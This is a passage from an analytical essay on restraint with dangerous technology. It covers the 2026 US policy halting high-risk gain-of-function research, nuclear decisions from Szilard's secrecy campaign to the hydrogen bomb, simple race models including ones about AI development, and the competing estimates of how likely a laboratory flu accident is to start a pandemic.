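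The risk categories that biologists adopted at Asilomar in 1975 were no more precise, but a scientist who misjudged one might have used the wrong level of containment and could correct it later. Under the new policy, a scientist who fails to recognise and report dangerous work can lose current grants and be ineligible for federal life sciences funding for up to five years. The grant terms also make compliance a condition of payment, which could expose an institution to a fraud claim. Given those penalties, a cautious university lawyer might well advise against an experiment that is almost certainly harmless.

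The official reply is in *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, a summary from ASPR, the part of HHS that prepares for emergencies. It describes the new rules as one clear standard that replaces "multiple, complex and subjective policies" and does not hinder basic research or work on medicines against bioterrorism. The rules seem less clear than that, but their broad wording has a better defence. Earlier rules applied to a limited list of pathogens, while the new ones depend on what the research could lead to, according to *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026), written for a federation of biology societies. No list can include a pathogen that nobody has made yet, so a policy aimed at new dangers has to use general terms, and agencies can add examples in their guidance.

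Others object to the ban itself. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) argued that shutting down such broad categories of research would impede the country's response to future outbreaks, according to *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* from CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota. ASM's chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, wanted the government to invest in safe facilities and training instead. The experts in Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) also thought that limits on carefully regulated work could leave the country less prepared.

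Segal's answer, safeguards instead of a broad ban, is roughly the one that biologists reached at Asilomar. ASM's members have grants at stake, so the claim deserves close examination, but that does not make it wrong. Much of the benefit that the government's own advisers described lay in the future, so the loss is hard to estimate. Bhattacharya replied, as quoted in MyChesCo's *HHS Bars Federal Funding for High-Risk Gain-of-Function Research*, that "the overwhelming majority of biomedical research provides enormous benefits to society" and that the framework singles out work that could create extraordinary risks. He is right about most research, and ASM would agree. The dispute is about the small share near the line, where harmless and dangerous work can look alike in a proposal.

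Changing a flu strain so that it grows well in eggs, which manufacturers need for the annual vaccine, can count as gain of function in the broad sense. The government clearly does not intend to stop this work, and the ban's requirement of serious harm to society should exclude it. Whether researchers would trust that reading depended on guidance that agencies had not yet written.

### The November deadline

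Agencies had 90 days from 20 July 2026 to set up the review body and 120 days to issue guidance to institutions, so the guidance was due on 17 November. The government only published the policy on 28 July, and counting from that date moves the deadline to 25 November. In a notice to grant holders, *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), NIH promised to meet the 120-day deadline and said that flagged projects would stay paused until its own requirements were in place.

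NIH seems to have let the earlier date pass. On 24 November, Harvard Medical School's *Regulatory and Policy Changes*, a page that tells the school's researchers which rules apply to them, still listed the policy among future changes and advised institutions to keep watching for guidance. The page was current enough to include a notice that NIH had issued on 16 November and NIH's 13 November guidance on a different biosecurity policy, for screening orders of synthetic DNA. NIH could evidently finish guidance on a related subject that month, so the gain-of-function rules were probably harder to write or agree on, perhaps because the White House must clear every agency's plan.

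Missing the date may not count as a breach. One part of the policy gives agencies 120 days to issue guidance to institutions, but another gives them 180 days to issue their own implementation guidance. The 180 days would run to mid-January 2027.

When officials are late, the researchers bear the delay, because their projects stay paused. By 24 November they had been waiting nearly 17 months since the deadline for identifying those projects. In 1975 the scientists who had stopped work ran the meeting that let them resume, but here the researchers have no control over the date. This makes the restraint more secure, since impatient researchers cannot vote to end it, as scientists did at Asilomar. It also means that a project can stay on hold for more than a year because nobody has finished the paperwork, whether or not the project is dangerous.

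### Work that no grant pays for

Control through funding reaches only the people who take the money. The White House acknowledged in the policy's first footnote that stopping all such research by American organisations would need a new law. A working group of officials is to consider further measures, including ones for privately funded work, but in mid-November the law firm Jones Day (2026) was still describing this as something the group "will explore". The bills listed in the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* would create an independent federal review or ban federal funding, and a funding ban would still not cover privately funded work.

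The gap is narrower for universities. Any institution that takes federal money for the life sciences must check all its research in the field against the definitions, whoever funds it, and report any privately funded work that meets them to its main federal funder every year. It doesn't have to stop that work, though the government strongly encourages it to. A company with no federal grants has no such duties, but the government warns that ignoring the rules may count against it if it ever applies for one.

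Companies sometimes follow rules that don't legally bind them, as they did with the NIH guidelines of 1976. Those guidelines are still in force, and NIH proposed in August 2026 to replace them with rules for a wider range of hazardous research. But companies in the 1970s had reasons to comply, including lawsuits and bills in Congress that threatened stricter rules. They also expected the guidelines to loosen as evidence came in. A company that thinks its product depends on a banned experiment has much less reason to follow a rule that does not legally bind it.

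The policy also mostly exempts work done on computers. Researchers may use federal money to design new biological agents with software unless an entity of concern is involved, but the policy applies once they propose to make the agents. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the White House will instead have a group of officials monitor the use of AI in biology.

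The administration has less control over research in other countries. It has urged them to adopt similar limits, but it can offer them little in return. The policy also gives up some of the influence that came with American funding. In 2013, researchers abroad who depended on NIH had to wait for the United States to set conditions before they could resume work. Under the 2026 policy, NIH will not fund any research in countries of concern. That keeps American money out of dangerous experiments there, but laboratories without American grants do not have to meet American conditions, and they can continue as long as their own governments fund them.

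## Does anyone stop when a rival may not? Nuclear weapons, 1939 to 1950

The most common argument against restraint is that if we don't build a technology, someone worse will, since a government can stop funding its own research but cannot stop a rival from funding the same work. Nuclear physicists and the politicians above them faced this argument at least four times between 1939 and 1950, and some simple arithmetic helps show what they disagreed about.

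### A rough calculation

The following inequality is only an illustration and does not come from the published literature. Suppose a developer must either build a dangerous technology or stop. Let

- p be the chance that the technology causes a catastrophe, whoever builds it;
- L be the loss from that catastrophe;
- R be the loss if the rival alone succeeds;
- q be the chance that the rival builds it if the developer stops.

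A developer who builds has an expected loss of pL. A developer who stops loses nothing if the rival stays out too. If the rival goes ahead, the chance of catastrophe is the same as before, and if no catastrophe happens, the rival wins. The expected loss from stopping is therefore q × [pL + (1 − p)R]. Stopping is better when this is smaller than pL, which simplifies to:

**[p/(1 − p)] × (L/R) > q/(1 − q)**

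Suppose the catastrophe would be 100 times as bad as the rival's victory. If p is 1 per cent, the left side is about 1, so the developer should stop only if q, the chance that the rival goes ahead, is below about 50 per cent. If p is 10 per cent, the left side is about 11, and the threshold rises to about 92 per cent. The table gives the highest q at which stopping is still better.

| Chance of catastrophe | L = 10R | L = 100R | L = 1,000R |
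|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 9% | 50% | 91% |
| 10 per cent | 53% | 92% | 99% |

If the rival is certain to build, stopping never helps, however large L is, because the catastrophe is just as likely either way. Similarly, the players in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a more elaborate model of the race to artificial general intelligence, race regardless of the size of the catastrophe. If the rival is certain to stay out, any risk at all is a reason to stop. The decision therefore depends heavily on q. Developers usually know little about q, and anyone who wants to build has a motive to exaggerate it.

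If Compton thought there was an even chance of a German bomb, then by this inequality his reported limit of three in a million would mean he considered human extinction more than 300,000 times as bad as a Nazi victory.

Four assumptions matter here. The first is that the risk is the same whoever builds the technology, but many developers think they would be more careful than their rivals, which is a reason to build. The second is that the technology brings no benefit except keeping ahead. Any other benefit is also a reason to build. The third is that stopping has no effect on the rival, although a rival who is racing out of fear might stop too. The fourth is that the developer has to decide once and for all and cannot wait until the technology is safer.

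### Two models of a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI, with no option of stopping. Each team chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. If the winner's safety level is 0.7, it has a 70 per cent chance of success and a 30 per cent chance of causing a disaster.

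All the teams feel the same enmity, e, towards one another, roughly R divided by L. When e is 0, a team does not mind who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Capability varies between 0 and a maximum, μ. When μ is small, cutting corners matters more than skill.

If nobody knows how capable any team is, each team chooses a safety level of μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1, where μ is how much skill matters, e is the enmity between teams and n is the number of teams. With two teams, full enmity and μ = 1, the safety level is one half, so half of all races end in disaster. With five teams, 80 per cent of races do. If enmity between the two teams falls by half, both take every precaution and the risk disappears. Teams that thought a disaster 100 times as bad as losing would cut corners only if skill hardly mattered.

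More surprisingly, knowledge can make the race more dangerous. When the two teams with full enmity learn their own capabilities, or each other's, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 per cent. A team has a reason to take more risks if it knows it is weak, or to hurry if it is ahead and knows its rival is close.

In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) model when states deploy a technology early instead of waiting until they have learned how to make it safer. If enmity is moderate, or the lagging state is not very capable, that state holds off unless it catches up. If enmity is high and the gap is small, it cuts corners to try to win, and the shared risk falls if it catches up. They also found that making a technology safer can backfire by encouraging states to use it. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes their model as combining a nuclear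 arms race with a patent race.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that players who were behind chose the unsafe option more often, and that players also responded to what their opponents had just done. But the players were not risking a real catastrophe, so their choices are weak evidence of how frightened people would behave.

Enmity between competitors increases the danger in both models, which suggests reducing it may be as useful as persuading developers that the technology is dangerous. But in both models, each competitor is a single decision-maker that weighs the risk of disaster before acting, and American nuclear weapons policy was not made that way.

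### Szilard's attempt to keep fission secret

Szilard had thought of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and feared it from the start. He patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. When he heard about fission in January 1939, he realised that a chain reaction might be possible if each split nucleus released more than one neutron. He wanted physicists to stop publishing their work on it and share their results privately among laboratories outside the dictatorships, but he did not ask them to stop the research. In terms of the inequality, he was trying to lower q, the chance that Germany would build a bomb.

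*Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) reconstructs the story from letters and interviews. Fermi's first response to Szilard was "Nuts!" He thought a chain reaction unlikely and believed that scientists had a duty to publish. But in March, after both men's experiments showed that fission releases neutrons, Szilard and Teller argued for secrecy. Fermi agreed to accept the majority's view and asked the *Physical Review* to delay the Columbia University papers.

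The plan also needed Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who led the strongest French group. Szilard had written to him in February, but only to say that a cable about secrecy might follow. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot-Curie about Fermi's own fission experiments and did not mention secrecy. No cable came for weeks, so the French assumed the idea had been dropped and published their discovery that fission releases neutrons.

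On 31 March the physicist Victor Weisskopf cabled a definite proposal. Scientists would still send papers to journals, to establish who had made a discovery first, but the journals would not print them until it was safe. Two leading British physicists promised support, a rival group in Washington agreed to co-operate, and Niels Bohr agreed despite his doubts. But Joliot-Curie replied that his opinion was "to publish now".

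Joliot-Curie had several reasons to publish. He believed in open science, and he and his colleagues doubted that everyone would keep an unprecedented pact which, as far as they knew, came from two refugees on the fringes of Columbia. The rivals he had in mind were friendly physicists in New York, not the Germans, and if they published first, the French might lose the credit and the money they needed to develop nuclear power. A mistaken news release also made the French team think that Americans had already announced their result. They thought a bomb was many years away, which was true of the only kind anyone then had in mind, made from tons of natural uranium. Since Joliot-Curie thought the danger was small and others were likely to publish, staying silent made little sense to him.

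The next paper from Joliot-Curie's group, on 22 April, estimated that each fission released between three and four neutrons, though the true figure is about 2.5. It prompted George Thomson in Britain to warn his government, and German scientists to write to the education ministry and the War Office. Weart thinks Szilard's plan came "within an inch of success". That seems generous, because Ord notes that Fermi, Joliot-Curie and Oppenheimer all thought of the chain reaction within about a week of one another. Silence would probably have gained some time, but other physicists would soon have found the same thing.

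Szilard kept trying, and in February 1940 he held back his own paper on how to build a reactor. That spring, Fermi and a student, Herbert Anderson, found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it a good material for a reactor. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish the figure, but George Pegram, a senior physicist at Columbia, persuaded him to keep it secret. German scientists got the measurement wrong and relied instead on heavy water, which they never had enough of. Weart suggests that publishing the figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. But Ord points out that Soviet physicists published a correct result for graphite, a form of carbon, in the *Physical Review* that same year, and nobody who could have used it seems to have noticed. German physicists might have missed Fermi's paper too, though his name would have made it harder to overlook.

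Censorship became nearly complete in June 1940, after a Berkeley paper revealed the first step towards making plutonium and physicists as far away as Britain protested its publication. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin used his seat on a scientific committee to ask journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them. Physicists whose papers were withheld would get credit later, with the original date. Within weeks the committee was reviewing all American work in the field, without government involvement. Ernest Lawrence, who ran the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier.

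Breit's plan made it much easier for scientists to keep quiet, and the fall of France made the danger hard to dismiss. But everyone who joined was on the same side, and they kept working. They withheld their papers to get ahead of Germany, so this restraint was part of the race.

### The letter to Roosevelt

Less than four months after Joliot-Curie's refusal, Szilard was urging the United States to speed up its nuclear research. He proposed and drafted Einstein's letter to Roosevelt, which Physics World's *Leo Szilard* dates to 2 August 1939. *The Science & Politics of Leo Szilard* explains that Roosevelt knew of Einstein but not of Szilard.

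Szilard feared the bomb as much as ever, but once he could not keep the Germans from learning about fission, he wanted the United States to build one before they did. Under the inequality, a high enough q makes building the better choice even for someone who is very afraid of the technology.

He had good reasons to think q was high. Ord dates moderate German government support for nuclear work to 1939, a year before Britain's. The American government spent only about $15 million in the next three years. It left the work to a slow committee whose chairman filed away a British report on how to build a bomb. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist, flew over from Britain to find out why nobody had replied. The American effort expanded rapidly only from September 1942, when General Groves took charge.

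By then the danger was receding. *Are you really in a race?*, an essay on this episode and the later American fear of a "missile gap", says that Germany decided against a Manhattan Project in 1942, the same year the United States began its full-scale effort. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) notes that a state that overestimates its rival may invest too much in capability and so increase the risk.

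The mistake was understandable, because a German bomb would have been a disaster and the Americans could not see inside the German programme. But they made little effort to check the belief that led them to spend enormous sums. Ord finds it surprising that the United States and Britain apparently did so little spying on German nuclear work, even though they repeatedly sabotaged its heavy water supply.

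### When the rival dropped out

In 1939, the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat first saw that an atomic bomb might be possible. The Independent quotes him as saying that he feared someone would build it but that "the thought that I would do it did not occur". He joined the British team at Los Alamos because he thought the Allies needed a bomb to deter Hitler from using one.

In *Rotblat Account*, an excerpt from a 1985 essay, Rotblat recalled a dinner in March 1944 at which Groves said the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. This shocked Rotblat, because thousands of Soviet soldiers were dying every day fighting Germany. Late in 1944 he learned that Germany had abandoned its bomb project. *Joseph Rotblat*, a study of his life, quotes him as saying that he then decided his presence was "no longer justified". He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

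When q is close to zero, the inequality favours stopping, whatever the level of risk. In the Armstrong model, a leader far ahead of its nearest rival takes every precaution. But the project continued without slowing down, and the first test took place seven months later.

Rotblat asked other scientists why they had stayed. Most often they said they wanted to know whether their calculations were right, and that the debate about using the bomb should wait until after the test. Some thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Others agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. He thought these three groups together were a minority, and that most scientists were content to let others decide how to use their work. He was recalling this 40 years later and had reason to think well of his own choice, but several of the answers he reports reflect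 poorly on people he knew and liked.

By then the project also had momentum. It employed about 125,000 people at its peak in June 1944 and had spent more than half of its wartime total by the end of that year. Finishing the bomb would therefore cost far less than starting it had, and stopping would have forced officials to explain why they had built huge factories for nothing.

The inequality includes only one rival and assumes that everyone on a project fears the same one. Rotblat feared Germany, many of his colleagues wanted to defeat Japan, and Groves was thinking about the Soviet Union. Once Germany was no longer a rival, Rotblat lost his reason for being at Los Alamos, but Groves still had his. Yet the Soviet nuclear programme had only about 20 scientists in 1943, and it expanded immediately after Hiroshima proved that a bomb could work. By finishing their bomb, the Americans made the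 Soviet Union more likely to build one.

Scientists also found it hard to share doubts. When Rotblat asked to leave, the head of intelligence at Los Alamos produced a file accusing him of being a spy. The accusations did not hold up, but officials still forbade him to tell colleagues why he was going, so others who were thinking of leaving had no way to learn that he had left on principle.

Scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory, whose main work was largely finished, discussed what would come next. According to CERN Courier, Szilard and James Franck were prominent among those who tried to tell policymakers that the ideas behind the bomb could not stay secret. Physics Today's *The early days of Pugwash* records that the scientists' warning, and then a petition from Szilard urging restraint, went unheeded before the bombs fell on Japan. Szilard's earlier request that the government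 build a weapon, also motivated by fear, had influenced it.

A report by Samo Burja and Zachary Lerangis attributes such failures to the fact that only decision-makers can reliably affect decisions. Langosco (2022), reviewing the report in *Linkpost*, is not fully convinced, and accepts only that people who want to influence decisions need to understand the institutions they deal with. This weaker claim fits Szilard better, since he got his way with Einstein's letter, and with censorship once Breit had found a committee that could act.

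### The hydrogen bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, sooner than most American officials expected. Teller and others called for a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb, which could be hundreds of times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American nuclear weapons programme, asked its General Advisory Committee for advice. Oppenheimer chaired the committee, and Fermi was a member.

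At the end of October, all eight members present advised against a crash programme, even though they thought a determined effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years. Six of them warned that it might become a weapon of genocide and hoped American restraint would set an example. The other two, Fermi and the physicist Isidor Rabi, called it "an evil thing considered in any light". Fermi and Rabi wanted the United States to invite other countries to promise not to build one, and thought existing instruments would probably detect a test by any country that broke the promise.

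Six members of the committee also answered the argument about the rival. They wrote that an American hydrogen bomb would not deter the Soviets from building their own, and that if the Soviets used one, the United States could retaliate about as effectively with its large stock of atomic bombs. In the inequality, this means they thought R was small. The committee's restraint was limited, since it also supported making more atomic bombs.

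The commissioners voted three to two against the crash programme, but the decision was President Truman's. On 31 January 1950 he met his three advisers on the question for only a few minutes. He reportedly asked whether the Russians could build the bomb, and when the advisers said yes, he decided to go ahead. Their answer established only that a Soviet bomb was possible. Whether to stop also depended on how likely the Soviets were to build one, how much worse off the United States would be if they alone had it, and how dangerous the weapon was for everyone.

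Truman was right to think the Soviets would probably build a hydrogen bomb. Their physicists had been working on designs since at least 1948. The United States exploded its first large fusion device in November 1952, and the Soviets tested a bomb that used some fusion in 1953 and a much more powerful type in 1955. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet bombs, later wrote that Soviet leaders would have seen American restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness, much as Soviet officials disbelieved Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons 20 years later. So the hope that restraint would set an example was probably mistaken.

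The committee's argument about R has held up better. Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, later argued that the United States could have waited for a Soviet test and then caught up without serious danger. Nobody can be sure, but his argument is plausible because the American stock of atomic bombs was much larger than the Soviet one.

Truman's decision also changed what the scientists did. Bethe had refused to work on the hydrogen bomb, but he joined after the Korean War began in June 1950, hoping to find that it was impossible. Fermi worked on it too. In 1951 Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a much better design, which Oppenheimer later called "technically so sweet" that nobody could argue against it. His remark suggests that some of the opposition in 1949 came from doubts about the old design, even though the committee had thought the weapon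 would probably work.

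## Can the danger be measured, and on whom would it fall?

Biologists in 1974 and critics of flu research 40 years later feared much the same accident, in which a new organism escapes from a laboratory and spreads. The earlier fear had largely gone by 1980, but the later one has persisted despite a funding pause and a review system, and neither side has persuaded the other. One reason for the difference is that scientists found a way to test the earlier fear, while nobody has found a safe way to test the later one.

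### A fear that an experiment could test

At the time of Asilomar, biologists had little evidence and, as Grace describes, relied on intuition and speculation. Judging the danger required expertise in infectious disease, which most of them probably lacked. Bernard Davis, a Harvard bacteriologist, reasoned from natural selection that altered organisms should lose out to their natural competitors. Biologists also knew that laboratory mutants tended to be feeble. But a general tendency could not rule out a dangerous exception, such as a gut bacterium that gave people cancer.

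Malcolm Martin, Wallace Rowe and their colleagues at the NIH tested the fear directly by doing a version of the experiment that Berg had postponed in 1971. They used polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in mice. Polyoma infects mice very easily, so if bacteria could pass on a tumour virus at all, an experiment with polyoma and mice was likely to reveal it. The team worked in a maximum-containment laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland, once the centre of the American biological weapons programme.

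They put the virus's DNA into gut bacteria and exposed mice to the living bacteria, but the mice did not become infected. Some forms of the joined DNA did infect mice when the team injected the DNA without the bacteria, but far less readily than the virus itself. The virus's genes therefore seemed much less dangerous inside bacteria than in the natural virus, which scientists already handled routinely.

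The results of the mouse experiments appeared in *Science* in March 1979. The NIH had already relaxed its 1976 guidelines once, at the end of 1978, partly because specialists in gut infections had met in 1977 and concluded that foreign DNA would not turn the standard laboratory strain into an epidemic germ. The mouse experiments could have had little influence on that decision unless officials knew the results early. They had more influence in January 1980, when the NIH loosened the rules much further.

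Two critics, Barbara Rosenberg and Lee Simon, had argued in *Nature* in December 1979 that the experiments did not cover all the risks. They were right, because the team had tested one virus in one kind of bacterium. But the team had deliberately chosen a combination that was likely to go wrong, much as LA-602 had overstated the danger of igniting the air, and a reassuring result from a harsh test is stronger evidence of safety than one from an easy test.

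The experiment was possible because scientists could cause the event they feared on a small scale, in animals, behind air locks. It took long enough that the results came out four years after the moratorium had ended. Research had already resumed by then, but the rules were loosened only after the evidence came in.

### Two estimates, 30 million times apart

Nobody can run the equivalent test for flu. Virologists use ferrets to study how flu spreads between mammals, but only infecting people would show whether a strain that spreads among ferrets also spreads among humans. The two sides therefore had to estimate the risk by multiplying the probabilities of the steps that lead to a pandemic.

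Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, supported the American funding pause and offered a rough calculation to start a proper assessment. (Marc Lipsitch is an epidemiologist at Harvard, and Thomas Inglesby directed a health security centre.) American laboratories working with dangerous agents had reported four infections of staff in high-containment facilities over 2,044 laboratory-years, a laboratory-year being one laboratory working for one year. That is a rate of about 0.2 per cent a year. Models of flu suggested that such an infection had a 5 to 60 per cent chance of spreading widely. Multiplying the two gives:

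**4/2,044 × (0.05 to 0.6) ≈ 0.01 to 0.1 per cent per laboratory-year**

Lipsitch and Inglesby then assumed that a pandemic would infect 24 to 38 per cent of about 7 billion people and kill between 1 and 60 per cent of those infected, which gives roughly 17 million to 1.6 billion deaths. The published range is 2 million to 1.4 billion, but the lower figure looks like an error, because their expected toll of at least 2,000 deaths per laboratory-year fits 17 million much better.

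Fouchier, in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (2015), replied that these averages did not describe his laboratory in Rotterdam. None of the four infections had involved a virus, so he put the starting rate at less than one in 70,000 for each person with access in a year. He divided this by 10 for his laboratory's stricter precautions, then reduced it by 65 per cent because his staff were vaccinated and by a further 80 per cent because they would get antiviral drugs after any exposure:

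**1/70,000 × 0.1 × 0.35 × 0.2 ≈ 1 in 10 million per person per year**

Ten people had access to the laboratory, so he expected an infection less than once in a million years.

Fouchier also started from the 5 to 60 per cent chance of spread, but he divided it by 100 because a vaccinated and treated worker would shed less virus, and by another 100 because the laboratory would quarantine anyone exposed. He halved the result because viruses adapted to ferrets should spread less well among people:

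**(0.05 to 0.6) × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.5 ≈ 1 in 400,000 to 1 in 33,000**

Fouchier gave his figures per person, so the table converts them to a laboratory with ten staff.

| Chance | Lipsitch and Inglesby | Fouchier |
|---|---|---|
| A worker catches the virus in a given year | 1 in 500 | Below 1 in 1 million |
| That infection spreads widely | 5 to 60 per cent | Below 1 in 400,000 to 1 in 33,000 |
| The laboratory starts a pandemic in a given year | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | Below 1 in 400 billion to 1 in 33 billion |

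The estimates differ by a factor of 30 million to 40 million. They are about 2,000 times apart on the chance that a worker is infected and about 20,000 times apart on the chance that the infection spreads. The main disagreement is therefore over spread, and nearly all of that gap comes from Fouchier's two divisions by 100.

### Testing the links

Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015), in *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"*, called the factor of 10 arbitrary and said that Fouchier had no data for the factor of 100 he assumed for quarantine. Based on clinical studies, they estimated that drugs and vaccination would make a worker 5 to 8 times less infectious, not 100 times. They also argued that he had counted some protection twice, because many of the workers in the American record were already vaccinated or promptly treated.

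They also objected that when an event has not happened in a number of trials, its true rate could still be as high as about three divided by that number. With no reported viral infections in 2,044 laboratory-years, the rate could therefore be as high as 0.15 per cent, close to the 0.2 per cent that Fouchier was trying to replace. By the same rule, it would take three million laboratory-years without an infection to show that a laboratory infects a worker less than once in a million years. The American laboratories in the sample would need about 10,000 years to reach that total.

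The greatest weakness in Fouchier's calculation is that he multiplied the effects of his safeguards as if each worked independently. Antiviral drugs and quarantine both depend on somebody noticing the exposure. If one infection in 100 goes unnoticed, and that worker goes home and spreads the virus at the ordinary rate, Fouchier's estimate of the chance of spread is too low by a factor of about 100. Lipsitch and Inglesby pointed out that nobody could find a direct cause for most laboratory infections. In all three of the widely reported accidents at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2014, staff had sent out material that they wrongly believed was safe, and the original laboratory's precautions do not protect people elsewhere.

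Fouchier halved his risk estimate for ferret-adapted viruses, which created another difficulty for him. If viruses that spread among ferrets are often harmless to people, the experiments are less dangerous but also less useful for predicting which natural strains threaten people. Lipsitch and Inglesby also recalled that he had once described his creation as "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make".

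Fouchier was right, however, that a laboratory with vaccinated staff and sealed cabinets should be safer than the average one. His critics had listed such precautions among the reasons their figure might be too high. He could also say that a decade of these experiments had produced no recorded infection. The critics' estimate is more believable than his because it rests on accidents that happened, but it is probably too high for his laboratory, and the range of possible answers is still very wide.

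### What a million-dollar assessment could not decide

The government wanted an independent assessment before it ended the 2014 funding pause. According to CIDRAP's *GOF risk-benefit analysis unveiled ahead of NSABB debate*, the NIH awarded the consultancy Gryphon Scientific a $1.1 million contract. Gryphon produced about a thousand pages in eight months.

Gryphon compared the risk of working with a modified virus with the risk of working with the natural one. If staff make mistakes at the same rate with both, that unknown rate cancels out when one risk is divided by the other. This let Gryphon identify which kinds of experiment would add most to the danger. It also found that only a small minority of laboratory accidents with the most contagious flu viruses would start a local outbreak, and only a minority of those outbreaks would become pandemics.

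Gryphon could not say how large the danger was. *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research* (Casagrande, 2016), the study leader's presentation to a National Academy of Sciences meeting, explained that human error causes most laboratory accidents but that almost nobody had measured it in biology. His team found data on animal bites and had to borrow the rest from other industries. This lack of data "prevented a rigorous assessment of absolute risk". He wanted biologists to study human error at least as seriously as the nuclear and chemical industries do, since an accident in biology could do more harm.

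Klotz (2015), in *A Commentary and Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific's Report*, tried to derive an absolute figure from the report anyway. He started with Gryphon's guess that three unreported infections might have happened in 2,000 laboratory-years of flu research. He reduced that rate for stricter laboratories, then applied Gryphon's 0.4 per cent chance that an infected worker starts a pandemic of seasonal flu. The result was a chance of 1.8 in 10 million per laboratory-year, thousands of times higher than Fouchier's highest figure and hundreds of times lower than the lowest from Lipsitch and Inglesby.

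Klotz assumed a pandemic would kill 90 million people, so even this middle estimate implied about 16 expected deaths a year for each laboratory. He thought no ethics board would approve an ordinary medical study with that many expected deaths, and he wanted a ban. But his estimate depends on a guess about unreported infections, so it cannot settle the argument between the other two.

Even a better estimate would not have settled the disagreement, because nobody had agreed how much risk was acceptable. Casagrande asked whether a hundredfold increase in risk from a low level was a good reason to refuse a grant when scientists down the hall might be working on natural strains that were more dangerous still. He thought much of the disagreement came from different opinions about the acceptable baseline.

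The government's biosecurity advisers discussed the report in January 2016. NSABB (2016), the minutes of that meeting, records complaints that the report overstated the danger and that it understated it. Fouchier objected that Gryphon had ignored his laboratory's extra precautions, and that any absolute estimate was hypothetical because nobody had recorded an infection with the relevant viruses. Inglesby objected that Gryphon had overstated the benefits, and that comparing other dangerous viruses with the 1918 flu virus made them look acceptable. David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, said that laboratories in other countries might copy the experiments with weaker precautions. Casagrande said that the absolute estimates were the weakest part of the work and should not be the basis for policy.

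Relman suggested that nobody should try to make an agent that is highly transmissible, highly virulent and absent from nature. This rule needed no probabilities, although regulators would have to define "highly" and might allow exceptions. The advisers preferred case-by-case review. *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, a 2024 review, recounts that they advised ending the pause once a system of oversight was in place, and the government did so in December 2017. The danger was no better measured than in 2014. Nine years later the government adopted a ban closer to Relman's idea, again without an agreed estimate of the risk.

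### Who would be hurt

When nobody can measure a danger, people deciding how much caution to take may judge it differently depending on whether they would suffer the harm themselves. The inequality for a developer facing a rival shows how much this can matter. With a 1 per cent chance of a catastrophe 100 times as bad as the rival's victory, stopping was better if the rival was less than 50 per cent likely to go ahead. A developer who counts only a tenth of the catastrophe's harm, because the rest falls on strangers, would stop only if the rival were less than 9 per cent likely to go ahead.

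A fire in the atmosphere would have killed the physicists, their families and everyone else. This shared danger made them take an improbable idea seriously, and it may explain why they were so careful with the calculation, but it did not make them wait for measurements.

In recombinant DNA research, laboratory workers faced the most immediate danger. Grace lists them first among those scientists worried about, then the public and the environment. Biologists therefore had a selfish reason to be careful, but their recorded fears were mostly for other people. Mertz did not want to kill a million strangers, and Watson objected in 1973 that the people killed might have had no part in the research.

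A flu virus would also reach laboratory staff first, yet most virologists were not very frightened. They knew the precautions well, and Fouchier's staff had vaccines, antiviral drugs and regular checks that people outside the laboratory lacked. The modeller Steve Eubank told the advisers in 2016 that the risk was worldwide but the benefits might not be. Alta Charo, a law professor, added that officials were deciding for people who had no say, and should therefore take more care.

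The Soviet programme is the clearest case of a danger meant for others, because its weapons were for use against foreign populations. The records are closed, so we don't know what its managers believed about the safety of their own citizens. The accidents at the Aral Sea and Sverdlovsk showed that Soviet citizens were not safe, but the people who died had not made the decision, and fear for the home population only led to the work being moved elsewhere.

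These cases only loosely fit the idea that builders show more restraint when they share the danger than when it is aimed at an enemy. The physicists carried on despite the most widely shared danger of all, while the biologists stopped over a smaller one. A shared danger was not always necessary, either, since some people held back when the harm would have fallen mainly on others. Rotblat left Los Alamos although the bomb was meant for an enemy, and Fermi and Rabi called the hydrogen bomb evil regardless of who owned it.

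The cases are also too few to separate the effect of sharing the danger from other causes. The Soviet scientists worked in secret, feared a rival and answered to a state that wanted weapons, and any of these could explain why they did not stop. The biologists published their work and were not at war. Only one case involves a danger to all of humanity, and in that one a calculation removed most of the fear within weeks. The safest judgment is that builders who share a danger are more likely to investigate it, but that whether they stop depends more on what they find and what they would lose by stopping.

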